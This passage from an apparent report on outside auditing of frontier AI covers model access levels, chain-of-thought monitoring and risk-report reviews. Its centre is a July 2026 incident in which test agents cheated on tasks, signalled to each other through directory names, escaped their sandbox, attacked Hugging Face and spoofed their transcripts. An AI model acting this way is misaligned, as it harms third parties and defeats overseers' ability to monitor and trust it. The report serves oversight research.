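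These results do not show that ordinary API access is enough, because the best-performing tools require control over the text format, the user's words or the start of the answer, which a normal chat interface does not offer. And on the hardest versions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

They do suggest why training data mattered in the original game. Some of the best tools worked by getting the model to reveal traces of its training data. One version of the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made it write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how it treated such users. An auditor with the training data could have searched for such examples directly.

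### Doubts about interpretability

Sceptics argue that the methods for interpreting a model's internals are immature, that few testers can use them well, and that simpler methods sometimes work as well. Each of these claims has some support.

In the sandbagging game, a probe correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models across many tests. But it also raised false alarms about harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the opposing team had planted to confuse it. The investigators could not tell when to trust the probe and gave it little weight, although relying on it would have somewhat improved their predictions.

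Their 160 hours in the first phase amount to four people working full time for a week, but they were specialists who had prepared many of their techniques in advance. A less experienced group would probably get little from a model's weights in a week, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had no more time than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw output of their interpretability tools in several stages before agents could use it, because it was too long and noisy.

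Testers can sometimes identify a sabotaging model without access to its internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Software generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who read some of the most suspicious ones correctly identified all five models within two hours. The software alone had flagged only one saboteur. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and the hidden goal of one appeared in its written reasoning.

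Querying did much worse against a better-hidden flaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party in narrow circumstances. Neither standard prompts nor automated conversations reliably distinguished them from ordinary models, and detection improved only modestly when the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Finding nothing through queries would therefore have been weak evidence that a model had no hidden loyalty, though access to internals might not have helped either.

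Interpretability is also improving. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. On three tests of whether a tool can extract a secret from a model, this oracle beat every earlier interpretability method, and on two it matched or beat the best prompting method. In *AuditBench*, oracles of this type were among the strongest internal tools but did worse than the best prompting tools. That experiment used a fairly small agent from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

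Doubts about interpreting activations are strongest when an auditor wants to identify a model's reasoning or find out whether it has a hidden goal. They apply much less to fine-tuning, because the tester doesn't have to interpret activations. The tester retrains the model, repeats the test and compares the scores.

### Claims that justify white-box access

White-box access is now justified for testing claims about what a model could do after someone modifies it. If a developer says that an open-weight model is safe because training removed its knowledge of dangerous biology, a tester should try to restore that knowledge before release, since anyone can try afterwards. The same applies to claims about what thieves could do with stolen weights. To test a claim that a closed model lacks a dangerous ability, a tester also needs a helpful-only version and some fine-tuning, but not a copy of the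 weights. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a tester's own examples as grey-box access when the developer keeps control of the training method.

Outside testers also have a good case for access to activations and steering when a developer relies on clean test results and the model may have recognised the tests. If steering the model away from recognising tests makes it behave worse, the original results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. If its behaviour doesn't change, the testers learn less, because the steering may have missed the relevant signals.

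Checking claims about a system's outputs usually does not justify access to its internals. Goyal and colleagues simulated fairness audits of 1,650 small prediction programs, measuring the gap between the average predictions for two groups. When the auditor's own software was powerful enough, making more queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contained the necessary information and the auditor mainly needed more of them. The same reasoning applies to measuring a chatbot's failure rate in ordinary use.

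Claims that the outputs are genuine are an exception. In another of their experiments, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the program's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Its AUROC rose by 0.08 on average when it could also see the raw score behind each prediction, and by about another 0.11 when it could see the internal layers. The programs were tiny, with five inputs each, so the experiment supports the principle that deeper access helps more than it supports any particular access rule for frontier models.

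No form of access yet lets a tester certify that a model has no hidden objective. Access can still be worth granting because it may uncover problems. A tester can also report how often the same methods found objectives that researchers had planted in other models. That success rate would not apply directly to the model under audit, because it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours help as much with behaviours that arise naturally (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

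## Written reasoning, activity logs and incident reports

Even a test with full access to the weights examines a model only under conditions the tester chose. Records can show what a model did over days or weeks, including things nobody had thought to test. For AI agents, these records are mainly the model's written reasoning, logs of its actions, and incident reports.

### The chain of thought as evidence

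Most frontier models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, can show testers why a model did something. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a security incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to the original and observing the outputs, without seeing its code. The agent found a flaw in the setup, reached the code and copied it exactly, and the training software rewarded the result. Anyone who saw only the finished library would have thought it was excellent programming. OpenAI searched old chains of thought and found that such cheating had increased over several training runs. A record of the agent's actions would also have shown the copying, but the reasoning can show whether a model considered something a legitimate shortcut or cheating, and whether it suspected that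 it was being tested.

A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results to build on them later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, makes this point about models trained to reason at length before acting. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

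Outsiders often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose a model writes that a command is probably forbidden, decides against it, and runs it anyway ten lines later. A summary might mention only that the model ran the command, and the tester would lose the evidence that the model expected to break a rule. Li, Ma and colleagues did not measure how much summaries leave out in practice.

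### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a particular monitor, whether a person or a program, can use it to detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline would.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that influenced them. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes on a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of a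 hint as well as an AI monitor did after reading the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

For small influences like these, a tester would learn more from the model's activations than from its written reasoning. But a model can adopt a hinted answer without working anything out, so during a task that takes days it could probably leave less out of its written reasoning than these results suggest.

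Even when the reasoning contains the relevant information, a monitor may misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues had three open-weight models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the smallest model, the jury's grades were right 42% of the time, compared with 53% if it had graded every analysis as correct. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people who graded the smallest model's analyses agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible.

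In another experiment by the same researchers, a monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the researchers could not confirm that the reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the experiment did not show any benefit from reading the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa.

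A developer that relies on reasoning monitors as a safeguard should give testers the reasoning and report how often the monitors catch known cases of the behaviour they are meant to detect and how often they raise false alarms.

### Training and design that make reasoning less informative

Testers need to know whether a developer ever rewarded or penalised a model's chain of thought during training. If grading software lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can score higher either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the grader may be unable to tell which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a similar problem in older models, whose step-by-step answers were under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output. OpenAI plans to make wider use of software that discourages unsafe behaviour during training.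 If that software reads the chain of thought, it could make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

A model's design also affects how much its written reasoning reveals. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in part of its GPT-6 Astra model, and that this had alarmed some safety experts. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it produces the next word. This lets it do more computation per word, but the extra computation doesn't appear in the text.

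OpenAI had earlier described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might change. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers told them to try. It found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

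Astra's design leaves some of its reasoning visible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that the amount of hidden step-by-step reasoning has an upper limit, and that OpenAI probably kept it close to that of existing models. Outsiders could judge such claims better if developers published an estimate of that amount. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing anything down, to support the group's call for companies to share this kind of information. Publishing an estimate for each new model would help testers judge how far to trust a chain of thought that shows no problems, and would probably reveal much less than a full description of the architecture.

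### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

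The agents worked in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and could install software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from this group. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that other agents could read the names of directories they created in Artifactory, so they used the names as messages. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

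OpenAI's records had contained traces of the agents' behaviour since the spring. The table draws on OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the records showed | Who learned of it and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access during training | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| June 27 | Scanning of OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
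| July 5 | An unauthorised Artifactory account, after heavy agent traffic had brought the service down | Responders took Artifactory offline and fixed the flaw they had found; cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | More than 17,000 logged events from the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours |
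| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out about its models' involvement three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

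OpenAI had relevant records about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. Responders had come across the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An outside monitor would have needed to see the alerts and staff's decisions about them, which no test of the model would have provided.

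### What the reasoning added to the investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

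Access to the agents' reasoning changed what outsiders could conclude about their motive. Hugging Face had used its log of actions to reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the stolen credentials, but could not determine from it why the agents had come. News reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted information about the scoring program. They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, which it did not do, and disqualify them for cheating. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60%, while roughly 30% mainly wanted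 to find solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The reasoning also provided evidence about what the agents understood. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many similar passages, so the attack was not simply a misunderstanding of the task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. These findings would help a tester predict how such a model would behave under human supervision, though they are weaker evidence than a test with human supervisors.

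These conclusions depended on how many transcripts OpenAI provided and how it chose them. METR first worked with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked random messages from the board and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had touched the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR could attribute 99 of 100 random messages to agents in its collection. One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the missing share, which is consistent with METR's estimate that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the messages.

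During the third visit METR also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

The way METR read the transcripts was another weakness. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that its reading agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

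### What an agent log needs to contain

The problems that investigators ran into suggest what a useful log should record for each agent.

- The exact model version and its safeguards. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions but did not know which model was behind them. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the attack also ran with fewer safeguards than the public version, so the name alone would have been misleading.
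- The instructions, including messages from other agents. ExploitGym told agents to use only a specified flaw, and without that text nobody could show that they had exceeded their task. Some may have treated requests on the message board as instructions.
- Every tool call, its result and the time. A tool call is a request by the model to run a command or use another program. METR's transcripts had times only for the start and end of each run, so the investigators estimated the rest from dates that agents had happened to see while working.
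- Permissions and credentials. Many OpenAI workloads used the same Artifactory login, so the login alone could not identify which agent had done something.
- Human interventions. A tester who wants to judge the decision of June 27 needs to know who made it and what they had seen.

An agent must also be unable to alter the log. Agents in the July incident edited log files inside their sandboxes, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those separately. Some agents also interfered with the program that ran their commands, which did affect the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of this falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

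OpenAI reported the same day that no tampering it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by comparing an agent's transcript with records from the services it contacted, since an agent that falsifies its transcript may not control those records.

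How long a developer must keep logs depends on how long problems take to surface. Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack came 90 days later. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators could not have traced the message board back to its origin in May. Repairs can also destroy evidence. On July 6 OpenAI switched to a new installation of Artifactory, which cleared the old board. OpenAI had preserved the old system's storage, but METR saw no board activity from the ten days before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

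Privacy is a reason to keep logs for less time and share less of them. Logs of customer use contain private conversations, business documents and sometimes passwords, and a leak would expose more of these if the archive covers a longer period. A developer can run a tester's searches itself and return only counts, or share a small sample with names removed. The tester then has to trust the developer's search, which is a real drawback given how much METR's findings changed when it received a broader set of transcripts.

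Records of internal tests raise fewer privacy problems because no customers take part, but they may still contain other people's secrets. For example, the agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board. Hugging Face had credentials in its own logs too. It first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the data. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, so the credentials never left the company.

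### Systems used only inside the company

The July incident is strong evidence that keeping a model unreleased does not reduce the need for oversight. The main model involved was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used, and it still damaged another company's security. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly where its staff used models for programming, and much less in research work such as training and testing.

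Testing a public product also reveals little about how the same company's models behave internally. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. Some ExploitGym agents were also allowed far more reasoning than those products permit, and agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Outside testers therefore need internal logs to find out the conditions under which the developer's own systems run.

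OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning in all work where a model has access to tools. It wants its system to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An outside monitor could check whether OpenAI meets these goals by comparing the number of alerts in its records with the response times and pauses, and by asking what share of internal work the monitoring covers.

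OpenAI also states that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI has improved its searches for this behaviour with hindsight. A tester should ask how the system performs on incidents that its designers had not seen.

### Incident reports as evidence

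An incident report can prove that a danger is possible outside a test. Before July, a developer could dismiss many worrying test results because the scenarios were artificial. Booth writes that observers regard the Hugging Face attack as the first real case of AI loss of control, a danger researchers had long discussed. A report can also identify which safeguards failed, so testers know what to check at other companies.

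It is hard to get a failure rate from an incident report. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but METR gives the total only as tens of thousands because OpenAI withheld the exact number. If there were 20,000 agents in total, 3.5% took part, but if there were 90,000, under 0.8% did. Even the exact rate would not carry over to other settings, since the agents influenced one another and many would probably never have attacked alone.

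Counting reports does not solve this problem, because companies can report only what they detect. A company with thorough monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one whose models behave worse. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Consistent logging would make the counts somewhat easier to compare if outsiders also knew how much activity each company monitored.

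Early reports are often incomplete. On July 16 Hugging Face could not name the model, and METR substantially revised its report after each return visit to OpenAI. A law with a short reporting deadline will mostly produce first versions. These may be enough to warn other companies, but they are a poor basis for judging the cause, so testers also need the later corrections.

The company that writes the report also has an interest in how it reads. OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. But in its own data, probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. METR could not settle whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, because the agreed scope excluded that question. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training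 and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited quotations from the raw reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said the redactions hid nothing else important to its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls.

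Testers can learn more from an incident report by recreating the conditions it describes. In this case, they would give a new model impossible tasks, a shared service and a large budget, and see whether its agents start cooperating to break out. Running the same test on the original model would show whether the new one had improved. METR could not test the original, a research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. That was a sensible way to contain it, but a developer could keep such a model available for supervised tests in a properly isolated environment.

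## Information about training, safeguards and company conduct

Logs and incident reports show what a model did, but they contain little information about how the developer trained it, what the developer found in other tests, or who approved the release. To learn those things, a tester needs access to the developer's files and staff.

| Information | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Training data | Did the developer remove dangerous material? Did the data include questions from a test that the model later passed? |
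| Training methods | Did the developer reward or penalise anything that makes later tests misleading? |
| Computing power used in training | How large a step is this model from the previous one? |
| Internal test results, including unfavourable ones | Has the developer seen abilities or faults that outsiders missed? |
| Safeguard design and thresholds | What should the filters stop, and how suspicious must a request be before they stop it? |
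| Security controls | Who could copy the weights, and what would prevent it? |
| Minutes of release decisions | Who approved the release, on what evidence, and did anyone object? |
| Staff interviews | Does the company work the way its documents describe? |

A test score can overstate a model's ability if the training data included the questions. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 chemistry questions correctly, or 90%, but a search of its training data finds 300 of the questions with their answers. If the model got all 300 of those right, it got 150 of the other 200 right, so 75% is a better estimate of its ability. To check a developer's claim that it removed dangerous material from the training data, a tester needs both the filtering rules and a sample of the data that passed the filter, because the rules may not have worked.

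Developers don't always know the answers to questions about their own training methods. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but METR would have relied on it without the follow-up question.

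METR also asked how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. Effective compute is an estimate of how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would need to reach the same performance. Anthropic gave METR estimates and explained some of its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

Unpublished facts about a developer's tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

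Safeguard thresholds are useful to both testers and attackers. If a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.8, a tester who knows the threshold can look for dangerous requests that score 0.7. An attacker who learned it could do the same. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with access to a developer's safety filters could learn their weaknesses and how to bypass them, and that this information would help adversaries if it leaked.

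Interviews can show whether staff agree with the company's written answers. METR asked to speak to Anthropic employees who had not seen the completed checklist. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence, particularly if the person volunteered, but the method is sound and easy to repeat.

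### How internal results change the reading of an outside test

An outside tester may get a lower score than the developer by using weaker settings. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of a set of 50 hacking tasks. An outside tester allows one attempt at each task, and the model solves 20, or 40%. The developer's staff allow ten attempts with better tools, and the model solves 40, or 80%. A tester who knew only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

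In its checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was good enough to elicit roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally, and that no undisclosed tools or settings unlocked further abilities. The same review discusses Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought that very expensive supporting software might make the model reliable on many hour-long programming tasks, for example by running it 1,000 times and using the consensus answer. Anthropic had published no results from such a setup. METR did not think the setup would make Opus 4 capable of serious sabotage, but greater reliability would weaken Anthropic's claim about the model's limits.

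Internal evidence can also help outsiders interpret an ambiguous result. METR's June tests of Mythos 5 could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with an ordinary improvement over its predecessors. Anthropic shared a small amount of further evidence, which suggested to METR that the improvement was indeed ordinary.

By September, when it assessed Mythos 5.1, METR had come to rely primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). It also ran a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of API access. METR probably could not have run 212 benchmarks in that time, so Anthropic's results gave it a much broader picture. However, any mistakes in Anthropic's testing could carry over into METR's assessment.

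### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework is too weak. To check compliance, an auditor needs the version of the framework in force at the time, dated test results, the reports that went to decision-makers, their approvals, and any staff complaints about violations. The auditor needs the right version because thresholds change. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

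An auditor checking adequacy asks whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low. The relevant records are the company's analysis of how a catastrophe might happen, its reasons for choosing each threshold, its tests of safeguards against skilled attackers, and its incident history.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place and compared the reported result with the threshold without noticing a flaw in the questionnaire. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have thought the chance was 45% and still chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

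The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the table with the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted about their answers had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic counted that person as a no.

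METR also questioned the threshold. AI that carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis could greatly speed up AI progress even if people still chose the direction of research. A model might therefore create much of the danger the threshold was meant to catch while staying below it, and better record-keeping would not fix that.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

The most detailed comparison of frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a study first published in December 2025. The researchers, from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). They weighted the criteria by importance and the four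 areas of risk management equally. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
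| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying each other, especially in governance. The low figure for risk analysis may mean that nobody yet has good methods to copy. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. An auditor would therefore struggle to check whether companies comply with these parts of their frameworks.

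In their frameworks, the companies promised little outside replication, in which outsiders repeat a developer's tests to check the results. Anthropic scored highest on replication of capability tests, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%. Both companies kept discretion over the involvement of outsiders. On replication of safeguard tests, 10 of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. All 12 scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

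Some frameworks had become weaker. Google DeepMind's earlier version described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. The later version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise of external testing for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect learning, and that a company's practices may be stronger than those it publishes. But each change makes the framework easier to comply with, so passing a compliance audit becomes weaker evidence of safe practice.

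The scores measure companies' written commitments, not whether companies keep them or whether the promised processes work well. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Anthropic scored zero on independent reporting, yet it let METR publish several critical reviews with few or no changes. The researchers chose the criteria and weights. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check these judgements.

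### Reviews of unredacted risk reports

A risk report sets out a developer's argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic wrote its first one on sabotage in 2025, as practice for obligations that its framework might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

METR read the unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. The report and METR's review went through several revisions between August and October. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9.

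The main remaining dispute was whether Opus 4 could hide a deceptive motive. Anthropic argued that it could hardly do so without planning the concealment in its written reasoning, where monitors would probably notice. METR replied that training might have made concealment a habit that needed no written planning, especially if training had also discouraged the model from writing about misbehaviour. Anthropic's private answers about training pressure strengthened this objection. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

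In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked more than two dozen questions about specific passages. It initially objected that Anthropic should check whether the model wrote openly about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic answered that the model generally did. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested with different infrastructure and different checks for cheating. METR still thought such behaviour was in tension with Anthropic's claim that training had largely succeeded in giving the model an honest character.

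Later reviews varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. For the November assessment of research speed, METR also received extensive non-public data. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

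### The objection that paperwork rewards good writing

Critics can argue that document-based oversight favours companies with skilled writers over companies with safe models, and the framework study offers some support for this. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the study, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other evidence of safety work, gave them 5% and 20% respectively. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, and acknowledge that they may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them.

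Reviews of risk reports have a similar weakness, because a developer can shorten the list of issues by revising the report without making the model safer. After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review, although the model had not changed. One of the minor issues was a sentence that combined two claims Anthropic should have stated separately.

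Disputes over wording can matter. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had described the research speedup as a factor of roughly two instead of less than two. An outsider would need to compare the published wording with the private figures to make that criticism.

The objection is therefore strong when outsiders only grade the documents, and much weaker when they check the claims in them. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure and its misleading summary of the staff survey both came to light because the company had made specific written statements that METR could question. Checking works less well when a company writes vaguely, or when outsiders cannot tell whether the records are genuine and complete.

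Auditors can also reduce the advantage of good writing by choosing some of the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues, who worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. METR recommended that Anthropic reserve some of its alignment tests and never use them to improve a model. Good results on those tests would then be better evidence that the model behaves well in general.

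## How much access a given claim requires

Outside testers rarely get all the access and records that might be useful, but many claims don't require all of it. Three schemes from 2025 and early 2026 offer ways to describe what a tester received and how much readers can rely on the result.

### Access levels for capability tests

Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities. They treat access to the model, information about the model, and time separately, because a developer may provide a lot of one and little of another. They then combine the three into Access Levels, each including everything in the level below.

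| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries through an API; versions from several points in training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; a choice of methods for picking words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective; full access to the filters |
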